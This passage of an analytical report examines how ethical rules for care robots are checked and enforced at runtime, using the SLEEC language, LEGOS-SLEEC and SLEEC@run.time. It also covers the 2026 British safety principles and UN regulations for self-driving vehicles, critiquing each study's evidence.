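Checking rules in pairs can miss faults that involve three rules. Suppose one rule makes the robot open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. A second makes it give a signal on request, and a third makes it open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. The second and third rules together make the first redundant, but neither does so alone. Pairs are easier for people to understand, however. The experts who worked with Getir Yaman and colleagues said that dealing with all the rules at once could be overwhelming.

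LEGOS-SLEEC also has gaps. Its conflict check looks for situations in which the rules block a required response, but does not look for some less direct conflicts. Its checks for insufficiency and over-restriction depend on people listing the harms and purposes beforehand. For example, the tool can find the fault concerning the unconscious person only if somebody has stated that the robot should help such a person.

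### From the rules to the robot

In the fourth stage, engineers connect the rules to the robot's sensors and actions. They also label examples in the training data as obeying or breaking the rules, and add software that blocks forbidden actions during operation, as in the rehabilitation robot in the next section.

Implementing the rules in software can reintroduce mistakes. According to Calinescu and colleagues, higher-priority triggers such as a smoke alarm override the software that enforces R3′. This is sensible, but the written rules contain no such priority, so the consistency check examined something different from what the robot would do. They also say that the software blocks a call unless the user assents, without mentioning whether the user is responsive. A programmer who followed that description literally would bring back the fault that R3′ was meant to fix.

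For the fifth stage, the engineers draw the robot's control software as a diagram in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots. A tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP and checks that every sequence of events it allows is acceptable under a given rule. If one is not, the tool prints it as a counterexample. In an imagined version of ALMI, the engineers had accidentally let the robot put its current task before an emergency. The tool produced a counterexample in which each tock stands for a minute:

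| Time since the fall | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 tocks | The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients |
| 3 tocks | The robot abandons the ingredients |
| 5 tocks | The robot finds that the user assents, and calls emergency support |

The call was due within four minutes, so the design breaks the rule. The check used R3, but the design would also fail R3′, which has the same deadline for a person who assents. Engineers might easily miss this delay in testing, because it appears only if the fall happens during another task.

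The example also shows a weakness in the idea of a measure. In the language, a measure is supposed to be something the robot can read immediately, but this robot learned whether the user assented only five minutes after the fall. Even a faster robot would have to ask and then wait for somebody in pain to answer. Calinescu and colleagues recognise the related difficulty that consent may remain valid for days while a robot's control software works in fractions of a second.

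Existing tools can also generate code from a RoboChart model, which reduces the risk of programming errors. The proof covers only the model, so engineers still need separate evidence that the robot detects falls and understands speech.

### What the evaluations found

| Evaluation | Systems | Rules | Faults in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getir Yaman and colleagues, pairs of rules | Firefighting drone | 17 | 8 conflicts, 22 redundancies |
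| | Dressing robot | 21 | 3 conflicts, 6 redundancies |
| Feng and colleagues, whole sets | Nine systems, including ALMI | 233 | 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restriction, 38 of insufficiency |

Five experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology wrote most of the rules for the drone and the dressing robot. They confirmed that all the reported faults were real, though many were fairly trivial. The drone had so few capabilities that several experts wrote nearly the same rule, and the dressing robot's conflicts came from experts using different names for the same capability. After corrections, nine rules remained for the drone and 16 for the dressing robot. When the researchers checked the two designs against the rules that applied to them, the drone broke one of two and the dressing robot broke one of five.

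The dressing robot's violation involved a fall and an abandoned attempt to get dressed at the same time. If the user gives up on getting dressed, one rule gives them two minutes to agree to try again before the robot calls support. The formal version of this rule blocks every support call during those two minutes, including a call for a fall, which the robot had to complete within one minute. An expert judged the one-minute limit too strict, and the proposed solution was to relax it. That would remove the violation, but someone who has fallen might then wait longer for help because of a rule about getting dressed. Treating the two kinds of call separately would be safer.

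Checking pairs can also be slow, because each additional tock multiplies the number of situations to examine. With the original deadlines, the checks took at most 38 minutes. When the researchers made the deadlines eight times longer, the redundancy check on the largest rule set did not finish within six hours.

LEGOS-SLEEC analysed each of its nine cases in under a minute. ALMI's 39 rules contained three conflicts and one genuine insufficiency. The total number of faults is uncertain. The evaluation's abstract gives 62, but the genuine faults in its results add up to 68. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, give 40 for the same number of rules.

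Whichever figure is right, the tool found many faults that the stakeholders had missed when they reviewed the rules by hand. They said that using it earlier would have saved them at least ten hours. However, they were also authors of the study, and nobody measured how many faults the tool missed.

Kolyakov and colleagues later simplified the tool's explanations. For a conflict between ALMI's rules, the old version listed 15 measurements, while the new one listed only the three that mattered. In a trial with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer, all four resolved conflicts faster with the new version, taking about 40% less time on average. The trial was very small, and each person used the two versions on different cases. The new version also completed words automatically, which may explain part of the time saved.

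### Help from language models

The checkers treat the names of capabilities as unrelated symbols, so they can miss conflicts that are obvious to a person. Suppose the rules require a robot with a low battery to mute its notifications and also to send the user a warning. A checker reports no conflict, because its input does not state that a muted robot cannot deliver a warning.

In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), Feng, Marsso and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, to suggest such connections, and its output identified these two actions as contradictory. Their method, RAINCOAT, then uses logical rules to remove inconsistent suggestions, and the stakeholders review the rest. The review is necessary because a wrong connection can be logically consistent and still make the checker report a conflict that does not exist.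 For ALMI, a useful connection would be that an unresponsive person cannot assent, the piece of common sense missing from R3.

The method also sets an order for repairs. Stakeholders should repair conflicts first, because a conflict rules out some histories and so can hide an insufficiency in them. Redundancies come last, because they do the least harm and repairing a conflict may remove them. Calinescu and colleagues mention another tool that uses a language model to help people understand and debug faults.

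These uses are fairly safe as long as the model only makes suggestions and the formal checker does the checking. They do not help with the choice between a one-minute and a four-minute ban, which the people affected still have to make.

### Vague words

Getir Yaman and colleagues asked their experts to replace phrases such as "in a few minutes" with exact times. This makes a rule checkable, but may make it more precise than its authors intended. Words like "undressed" and "highly distressed" are harder to replace.

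In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose treating such words as matters of degree by using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For the curtain rule, the user gives each type of clothing a value between 0 and 1 and sets a threshold for being dressed. In their example, the threshold is 0.8, trousers count for 0.5 and a shirt for 0.4. Somebody wearing both scores 0.9 and counts as dressed, while somebody wearing only trousers does not.

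Distress is more complicated. The robot compares the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature with a set of rules, each of which indicates low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8) distress. It then calculates a weighted average:

D* = (sum of wᵢDᵢ) ÷ (sum of wᵢ)

Here Dᵢ is the level that rule i indicates, and wᵢ is how well the user's readings match that rule. If D* is above 0.6, the user counts as highly distressed, and the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed. In the worked example, D* is 0.635, so the robot opens them.

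Letting users define "dressed" makes sense because standards of modesty differ. The distress score is less convincing. If only the medium and high levels contribute, a score of 0.635 means a weight of 55% on medium and 45% on high (0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635), yet the robot treats the user as highly distressed. A fever might also raise a calm user's score. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate the method on this one case and report no trial with users.

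The fuzzy calculation, which they also present as a way to resolve ethical dilemmas, only decides when distress is severe. The curtain rule had already settled that severe distress outweighs privacy. The calculation still turns a matter of degree into a yes or no, so somebody has to justify the cut-off of 0.6, just as they do the length of the ban in R3.

### Missing rules, disagreement and cancelled projects

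Insufficiency was the most common fault in the nine cases, and the most common repair was to add a rule. Adding rules could go on indefinitely. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every conceivable situation, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a set is sufficient. Leahy and colleagues expect that existing specification languages will be unable to express some ethical and social requirements. The SLEEC language already has smaller restrictions of this kind. Every ban must have a time limit, and a rule cannot require two responses at once.

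People may also disagree about the rules. A user might want the robot to respect a refusal for four minutes while the family would prefer one, and a consistent set of rules can favour either side. The eight stakeholders in the evaluation of the nine systems were three engineers, a safety analyst and one specialist each in law, ethics, philosophy and psychology. The list includes no patients or carers, who would have to live with the result. Calinescu and colleagues call for better ways to deliberate and formal criteria for when to stop. They also want robots to adapt to each user's preferences after delivery, but nobody yet knows how to do this while keeping the guarantees from the earlier checks.

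Calinescu and colleagues think the developer should cancel the project if the stakeholders cannot agree, or if the robot would need capabilities that are too expensive or do not exist. They regard this as a positive outcome, because it keeps a robot that could violate people's norms out of use and may reveal gaps in regulation or technology. The principle is useful because a team that has to deliver a robot whatever happens will be tempted to weaken the rules until the robot can meet them. But they give no example of a cancelled project, and they do not say who would decide if the developer wanted to continue. With ALMI, the decision could depend on whether any sensor can reliably distinguish an unconscious person from one who refuses help. If none could, the team could not safely put R3′ into practice, and would have to change the rule again or give up the emergency calls.

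## A rehabilitation robot: enforcing ethical rules during operation

A robot can still break its rules during operation even if the rules are consistent and its design has been verified. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes SLEEC@run.time, software that applies SLEEC rules while a robot is working. The monitors on the debris-removal arm could only report a violation, but an enforcer also changes what the robot does next.

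The example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. It shows patients exercises, counts repetitions with its camera, reminds them to eat and brings their meals. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends the robot their heart rate, activity and glucose trends. Nine rules govern how the robot treats patients.

### One rule, from camera to action

Rule S2 applies during training when the patient is not exercising. Normally the robot waits a minute and then shows the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions, in this order:

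1. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them.
2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they want to continue.
3. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it tells the patient that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

Suppose a patient stops after seven of ten squats:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sensing | The camera picks up seven squats and then no movement |
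| Translation | Software sets "exercising" to false and "fewer repetitions than expected" to true; "already encouraged" and "physical problems" remain false |
| Evaluation | The rule model finds that the first exception applies |
| Obligation | The model's output is "encourage the user" |
| Action | Software turns this into a task, such as speaking a sentence, and the robot carries it out |

If the patient still doesn't continue, "already encouraged" is now true, so the robot asks a question on its screen, such as whether they would like a longer rest.

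Engineers call this cycle a monitor, analyse, plan and execute loop. Monitoring covers sensing and translation. Analysis detects that a rule applies, planning selects the obligation, and execution turns it into action. The loop runs outside the robot's control software, which still plans tasks as usual.

The rule model is an abstract state machine. Its state is a collection of named values, such as whether the patient is exercising, and its instructions have the form "if this condition holds, change these values". At each step it clears the old obligations, reads the current conditions and applies all nine rules at once. Engineers can run this model directly, so the model they analyse beforehand also selects obligations during operation. This avoids a problem with ALMI, where a programmer could reintroduce a fault when turning checked rules into software.

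### The order of exceptions

SLEEC@run.time considers an exception only if all the earlier ones apply. Let C₀ mean that it is training time and the patient is not exercising, and let C₁, C₂ and C₃ be the conditions of the three exceptions. The robot alerts the nurse only if C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C₃ is true. In the language that Calinescu and colleagues use, the last exception whose condition is true determines the response, whether or not the earlier ones apply.

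The difference comes down to brackets. For a rule with two exceptions and responses O₀, O₁ and O₂, the two readings are:

O₀ unless C₁, in which case (O₁ unless C₂, in which case O₂)

(O₀ unless C₁, in which case O₁) unless C₂, in which case O₂

Troquard and colleagues chose the first reading, which SLEEC@run.time follows, and mentioned the second as a possible alternative. For S2 the choice matters a great deal:

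| Patient who has stopped exercising | SLEEC@run.time | Last true exception decides |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the set, no encouragement needed | Next exercise | Next exercise |
| Stopped early | Encouragement | Encouragement |
| Stopped early, encouraged, has a physical problem | Nurse | Nurse |
| Stopped early, not yet encouraged, has a physical problem | Encouragement | Nurse |
| Finished the set, has a physical problem | Next exercise | Nurse |
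| Finished the set after encouragement | Next exercise | Question on the screen |

Neither reading is better in every case. SLEEC@run.time's reading is better in the last row, because a patient who has just finished the set doesn't need to be asked how to continue. De Sanctis and colleagues defend the order as proportionate, since it keeps the robot from interrupting a session when the patient only lacks motivation. That is reasonable for a patient with a mild ache who stops early, because the nurse is alerted soon after the encouragement. But if a patient finishes every repetition and then feels ill, S2 never alerts the nurse, and the robot shows the next exercise.

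De Sanctis and colleagues expect the robot's ordinary mission software to handle severe problems. The safety of S2 therefore depends on a function outside the rules, and that function needs its own evidence.

The two readings could also undermine earlier checks. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) borrows a rule from Getir Yaman and colleagues' firefighting drone. When the camera starts, the drone must sound an alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home, unless the temperature is above 35 °C. If it is 40 °C and nobody is nearby, the SLEEC language requires nothing, but SLEEC@run.time requires the alarm. A team that checked this rule with one tool and enforced it with the other would have checked different behaviour from what it enforced.

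### Four experts and 750 tests

Four academics reviewed the rules in interviews of 60 to 90 minutes. All worked in computing and had published on SLEEC rules. GSSI Robotics' *Replication Package* adds that the team chose them partly because of earlier collaboration. They were well placed to find badly constructed rules, and one suggested a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness. But no nurse, physiotherapist or patient took part, although they would know best when encouragement becomes pressure.

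The experts also disagreed about which principle a rule served. Two experts saw the rule against sharing a patient's data without consent as respect for autonomy, while a third considered it a legal requirement. The team adopted the third expert's view. This choice doesn't affect how the robot behaves, but it would change an assurance case that traced the rule to a principle.

To test the enforcer, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 situations by giving the conditions random values. A Turtlebot 4, a small wheeled robot, supplied these values in place of real perception and received the resulting tasks. The enforcer ran on a separate computer and produced the obligation that the rules required in all 750 tests.

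This is good evidence that the software applies the rules faithfully. The zero-event formula used for Waymo's mileage gives 95% confidence that the enforcer errs in fewer than 0.4% of situations generated this way. However, random values test some branches much less than others. If each condition were true in half the tests, only about 23 of the 750 would meet all five conditions for S2's nurse alert (training time, not exercising, too few repetitions, already encouraged and a physical problem). These five conditions have 32 combinations, so engineers could test every combination.

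The expected answers came from the same rules, so the tests could not reveal a faulty rule. The printed rule for starting a session appears to be faulty. If a patient who values privacy is ready but the room is too warm, the robot is supposed to ask whether it may leave the door open. But the last exception makes it do nothing if it has not yet asked, so it never asks and the session never starts. The exception should presumably apply when the robot has already asked. Three of the four experts had helped to revise this rule. If the executable model contains the same condition, a robot that does nothing passes the test.

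Simulating perception also leaves out a hard part of the task, because a test can set "physical problems" to true, whereas a real robot has to infer them from a camera, a watch or what the patient tells it. Exercise makes this harder because it raises the heart rate, which Assadi and Inverardi use to estimate distress. For a 40-year-old, they class a rate between 90 and 153 beats a minute as medium and begin to count it as high above that. A healthy patient might exceed 153 after a set of jumping jacks, one of the exercises the robot demonstrates.

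De Sanctis and colleagues go beyond their evidence in concluding that the enforcer always returns the system to an "ethics-respectful" state. They define this as a state in which no rule is triggered, assuming that the rules are complete. By this definition, a patient resting normally between exercises puts the robot in an "ethics-critical" state, because S2's default applies. The tests checked which obligation the enforcer selected, not whether fulfilling it solved the problem. Nobody measured whether patients exercised more, felt respected or came to less harm. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss ethically relevant situations and that the experts' opinions were subjective.

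### Speed, and a trial on a real robot

The mean delay between a simulated change in conditions and the arrival of the obligation was 76.1 milliseconds, and the maximum was 104. Evaluating the rules took 1.68 milliseconds on average, and passing messages and preparing data took most of the rest. The delay is negligible compared with a one-minute rest, but it excludes the time a camera needs to recognise that someone has stopped, which could be much longer.

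A further 5,500 tests used 110 artificial rule sets of 10 to 60 rules, with 2 to 20 clauses per rule (a default plus its exceptions). The time to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. A set about as large as the 39 rules for an autonomous car in Feng and colleagues' study took only 15 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to limit the method. As rule sets grow, a more likely problem is that people can no longer foresee how the rules interact.

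De Sanctis and colleagues also ran S2 on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. ARI displayed exercises, asked the user how to continue and suspended the session when the rule required it. The trial shows that the enforcer can control a real robot, but it covered only one of the nine rules. The prototype did not yet implement time limits, so the trial did not test S2's one-minute rest. Time limits matter more for a mealtime rule that requires the robot to gently wake a sleeping patient within five minutes or else alert a nurse.

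### Changing the rules after deployment

Engineers can upload a new rule model while the enforcer is running, without changing the rest of its software. A centre could repair S2 this way, but the obvious repair, moving the exception for physical problems from last place to first, would make the rule worse. As SLEEC@run.time interprets the rule, a patient who stopped early in pain would then receive encouragement and a question on the screen, in that order, but the robot would never alert the nurse. A healthy patient who stopped early would see the next exercise.

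A separate rule that suspends the session and alerts the nurse whenever the patient has a physical problem would work better. S2 would then need a condition that the patient has no such problem. Otherwise both rules could apply, and the robot might encourage the patient to continue while announcing that the session was over.

Changing one rule therefore means checking the whole set again. De Sanctis and colleagues send revised rules back through formal analysis before uploading them. Their tools can detect when two rules set the same value differently. But opening and closing a door are separate outputs, so they could both be true at once. Engineers have to identify each such pair themselves and forbid it by adding an invariant, a statement that must hold in every state.

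Some pairs of incompatible actions are easy to miss. If a patient stops early because of low blood sugar and asks for food, rule S2 requires the robot to encourage more exercise, while another rule requires it to give the patient a snack and inform the nurse. Unless an invariant forbids this combination, the robot could do both.

Engineers also have to test any new condition against real sensor data and confirm that the robot can perform any new obligation. Calinescu and colleagues' process halts deployment if any stage fails, and an update should meet the same standard. If a rule causes trouble and no repair is ready, suspending it may be safer than rewriting it in a hurry. *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems* (Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) adds an "unless–until" clause for temporary suspensions. A centre could use one to stop the robot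 encouraging a patient until a physiotherapist has seen them.

In the design of SLEEC@run.time, experts such as ethicists, lawyers and specialists in the field write and refine the rules, while an administrator configures the system and inspects its logs. The design does not make anyone responsible for approving a new version. Yet *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman, 2025) points out that choices such as putting safety before autonomy require ethically defensible judgements. In a rehabilitation centre, a clinician responsible for patient safety should at least approve any change to the alerts. The upload also needs strict access control, because anyone who can replace the model can change how the robot treats patients.

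De Sanctis and colleagues are inconsistent about whose values the rules may express. In the paper on their process, they exclude individual preferences and base the rules on socially recognised values, but in the longer study they allow updates for individual users. Personal settings could be useful, and one rule already lets patients choose to exercise in silence. But a patient who finds the nurse's visits annoying should not be able to switch off the alerts without a clinician's agreement.

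### When an obligation collides with other tasks

An obligation overrides the robot's planned tasks. Before acting on it, the robot must reach a quiescent state, a stable point at which it can safely change what it is doing. If it is carrying a tray, it might have to put the tray down before it can help a patient. The measured delay of 76.1 milliseconds does not include this wait.

The override could interfere with safety functions. Suppose a patient collapses before the robot has encouraged them, and the mission software plans to call for help. S2 would require the robot to encourage the patient, and if that obligation overrode the emergency call, the ethical rule would make the robot more dangerous. De Sanctis and colleagues leave emergencies to the mission software but do not describe a priority that would protect its response. Engineers would need to prevent the enforcer from overriding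 emergency stops and emergency calls, and then test that this protection works.

Other designs interrupt the robot's work differently. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes an agent that replaces only its current task with a normatively preferable one and keeps the rest of its plan. This would work when the robot needs to offer a word of encouragement, but not when it needs to suspend the session, because the next exercise would still be in the plan. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) builds the exceptions into the task itself. Developers write one version of the task for the default and one for each exception, and the robot runs the version that fits the situation. An outside enforcer doesn't have to interrupt the task, but each new exception requires new code.

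None of these designs helps if every available action breaks a rule. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) defines this as an unresolved normative conflict. De Sanctis and colleagues suggest a future version could let the robot and the user negotiate an obligation. That might work for a choice between resting and stopping, but a patient who has collapsed cannot negotiate. The robot therefore also needs a safe default, such as stopping the exercise and calling a nurse.

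## British and UN rules of 2026 for self-driving vehicles

Researchers and small groups of experts wrote most of the rules for the care robots, whereas in Great Britain the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a government minister responsible for writing principles for self-driving vehicles. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, contains a draft. On 24 June, a UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The British draft and the UN regulations both leave officials much more to judge than older vehicle rules, which mostly set a test and a pass mark.

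### The ten British principles

The Act creates three stages of control. In type approval, an authority checks a vehicle design against technical standards. In authorisation, the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether the vehicle passes the "self-driving test". To pass, it must have a feature intended by its maker to drive autonomously and able to do so safely and legally. Once vehicles are on the road, regulators monitor their safety data and can impose penalties, and separate investigators look into incidents.

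The statement of safety principles mainly guides authorisation. In the draft, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as roadworks;
2. stay under control at all times, even when conditions change suddenly;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt its driving to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably and signal its intentions clearly;
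6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
8. interact safely with the emergency services and respond to authorised officials;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. suit the territory where it operates.

The Secretary of State must have "particular regard" to these principles, so if a vehicle fell short on one of them, the minister would have to weigh how much the shortcoming matters rather than fail the vehicle automatically. The minister must also report every year on how well the whole fleet's performance matches the statement. The department suggests that a regulator could also use the principles when deciding whether to investigate an incident or penalise a company. The statement does not cover the moment when a vehicle hands control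 back to a person, which comes under other parts of the framework.

### Who is a careful and competent driver?

Under the Act, self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The department proposes matching careful and competent drivers as the minimum standard, which is higher than the standard of average driving. Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers should use unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding British drivers driving in comparable places.

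People have disagreed about the standard for years. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, consulted on three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. All respondents wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but that was all they agreed on. When the previous government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

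Some critics find the standard unambitious for machines that never get tired. Others fear that a higher standard would deter developers and delay the safety benefits. One respondent thought very cautious vehicles might provoke human drivers into driving more aggressively.

The department rejects a higher standard partly because nobody has defined one that can be measured. This argument is weak, because the department also reports that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. Its better argument is that the UN rules use nearly the same standard, so a stricter British one would add to what manufacturers already have to show for the international market.

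How safe a self-driving car must be depends heavily on how "careful and competent" is defined. Suppose a child steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), and the car can slow by 7 m/s every second. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops after about 24 metres. One who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 35 metres and hits the child at roughly 29 km/h. Both drivers might seem careful and competent. If assessors chose the slower one as their benchmark, a self-driving car could hit the child at that speed and still meet the standard.

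Officials are trying to make the standard more concrete. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering holding automated lane-keeping systems to a stricter benchmark, that of a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

The public seems to find this approach natural. In six workshops that the department commissioned in three places, participants gave moderate support to the careful and competent standard. They liked it more once they understood that it was higher than average, but found the phrase ambiguous. They also described good driving more by what drivers do, such as anticipating hazards, than by crash statistics. One participant suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. A separate report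 by DG Cities found that many of its survey respondents did not treat safety as a priority. It also found that a standard above careful and competent could greatly increase public support, which weakens the department's case for stopping at equivalence.

### Behaviour instead of a numerical target

Some respondents wanted a numerical standard, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department decided against one because British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results soon. British roads have roughly five deaths per billion vehicle miles, so by the zero-event formula from the section on Waymo, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Police records also miss some collisions and are unreliable in some areas. Most fundamentally, a collision rate becomes known only after the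 vehicles are on the road, but the minister has to decide beforehand.

The second aim of the Act would be hard to express as a fixed number because human drivers may become safer. The government wants to cut deaths and serious injuries on the roads by 65% by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024. Suppose that self-driving cars caused half as many serious injuries per mile as human drivers do today, and that human drivers then cut their own rate by 65%. If the self-driving cars did not improve, they would then cause about 43% more serious injuries per mile than human drivers.

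The draft therefore relies on behaviour, because the department reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers, and road safety will improve. This is plausible for the situations assessors test, but good behaviour in those situations does not guarantee a good overall outcome. A machine can drive smoothly throughout a test and still make a mistake no human driver would make, as when the golf cart's detector labelled a printed car a "bed". The department expects self-driving vehicles to introduce different risks, so the annual reports are an important check on its reasoning.

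### Testing the principle on emergency services

The eighth principle, "detecting and responding safely to instructions" from emergency services and other authorised officials, shows how an assessor might get from a broad statement to evidence. The assessor first needs to know which instructions it covers. A British proposal for guidance on the equivalent UN requirement, summarised by the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (2026), gives examples. Officials may tell a vehicle to pull over, give way, stop after a collision, move out of the way, avoid a road or not overtake. They may do so with lights, sirens, spoken messages, written signs or messages on a light bar. These six instructions and five ways of giving them make up to 30 combinations, though some will be rare.

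One test scenario could be set at a junction with a green traffic light. An officer signals the car to stop, and a passing van hides the officer for two seconds. The car passes the test if it stays where it is until the officer waves it on. A similar situation led to one of Waymo's recalls in November.

A possible measure is the share of runs in which the car ignores the instruction. If the assessor wanted 95% confidence that this share was below 1%, the car would need about 300 runs without a failure. The runs would have to vary the officer's position, clothing and gestures, the light and the weather, because 300 nearly identical runs would mostly test the same thing. The principle does not specify the 1% limit, the confidence level or the conditions, so somebody has to choose and defend all three.

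After authorisation, the operator could record every encounter with an emergency vehicle or official, including those that went well. A regulator could then calculate a failure rate, which nobody outside Waymo could do for its cars' encounters with school buses in Austin.

The same guidance would let manufacturers use methods outside the driving system, such as remote intervention or allowing the officer to drive the vehicle. A test of remote intervention would have to include the remote worker, the radio connection and the worker's response time, because a car that recognises every gesture could still fail if no one responds.

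### Cyber resilience and explainability

The department considered making cyber resilience and explainability separate principles, but thinks other parts of the framework can cover them better. It describes its approach to cyber security in a separate call for evidence on the regulatory framework. It also left seat belts, software updates and cooperation with investigators to the conditions of authorisation, the licensing of operators and powers over vehicles in use.

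This makes sense for cyber security, because specialists have to examine a company's servers, suppliers and update procedures, and watching the vehicle drive would reveal little about them. But security also matters for the second principle, which concerns control, so the minister's decision would be incomplete if the people assessing the driving never received the security findings.

Explainability is harder to separate from the principles, because a regulator who investigates a failure needs to know its cause. In an October 2026 paper for the UN's working group, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, Japan describes this problem in "end-to-end" systems, which use a single AI model for the whole task, from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. These systems may respond more flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but people can see little of how they reach a decision,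 may be unable to reproduce it, and may struggle to find the cause of an accident. The British draft does not require a vehicle's decisions to be explainable, so it leaves open what the minister should do if a manufacturer can show that a vehicle behaves well but cannot explain a serious mistake.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. British officials have since sent the UN working group several papers on gaps in the UN rules, which British type approval is expected to apply.

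### Two UN rules under two treaties

The UN forum adopted two texts with largely the same technical content. They belong to different treaties and work in different ways:

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| How it takes effect | An authority approves a type of vehicle, and other countries applying the Regulation recognise the approval | Each country puts all or part of it into its own law, with either type approval or self-certification by manufacturers |
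| Position in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established, but it binds manufacturers only through national law |

News reports described both as adopted in June, but the Regulation had not yet been legally adopted. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments as a draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted, and take effect, unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so it binds nobody before the end of January 2027. After that, it will not apply in countries that have objected or given notice that they do not intend to apply it.

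The Global Technical Regulation leaves more to each country. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party to the 1998 Agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and to explain in writing if it finds that it cannot. The vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT explains in *The UN GTR for ADS* that the 1998 Agreement suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as in the United States.

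American officials have so far chosen voluntary guidance. In July 2026 NHTSA opened a year-long comment period on possible chapters of this guidance, including ones on safety cases, safety management and roadworks. China, by contrast, has a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. A Chinese delegate said that the national rules built on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions.

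### What a manufacturer has to show

In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the working group told the forum that the two texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). A manufacturer has to supply evidence about its own organisation, its test methods, the vehicle and what happens after launch.

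Evidence about the company comes from its safety management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to find hazards, train people, control changes and learn from incidents. Auditors examine whether the system exists and works. The proposed guidance covers the company's safety objectives, how it recognises risks throughout the vehicle's life, who is responsible for what, and how staff take part in a culture of safety.

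An audit like this can reveal that a company has no procedure for reviewing software changes. It is less likely to reveal that a seemingly sound procedure misses an interaction between two features, like the one that caused Waymo's cars to pass school buses. The European Commission has proposed amendments that would make audits more uniform and require a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

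The rules also require manufacturers to justify their test methods, especially simulation. If a simulated car stops 1 metre short of a pedestrian, but track tests show that the simulator underestimates stopping distances by 1.5 metres, the real car would have hit the pedestrian. Manufacturers therefore have to compare the simulator with physical tests in the conditions where they want to rely on it.

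The rules combine simulation with track tests, which are repeatable and can include dangerous situations, and road tests, which include unscripted events. The manufacturer draws on all three in a safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the purpose of the case is to demonstrate that the system can safely perform the whole driving task. The European Commission has proposed judging the coverage of the tests by the operating environment, the vehicle's skills, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. In a footnote, it acknowledges that none of these alone can robustly show that coverage is good enough. For example, a car might complete every type of scenario in dry weather and never be tested on a flooded road.

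Assessors can then run confirmatory tests. Under the proposed guidance, they may choose scenarios based on the claims in the safety case, and may test a vehicle inside its operational design domain, at the boundary or beyond it. For example, an assessor could test the claim that a car stops whenever rain exceeds its limits by gradually increasing artificial rain. This is a good use of a safety case because assessors can try to disprove each claim.

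Tests involving people should include users with a realistic range of skills and behaviour, not only engineers. BERT 2's volunteers would not have been suitable, since most of them came from robotics.

After launch, vehicles must record safety-relevant data, and manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. What manufacturers must report depends heavily on definitions. SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed guidance under which a performance problem would count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. A company could then argue that illegally passing a school bus at 5 miles per hour was not an unreasonable risk, because an injury was unlikely. The European Commission wants more measurable criteria for the different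 classes of report.

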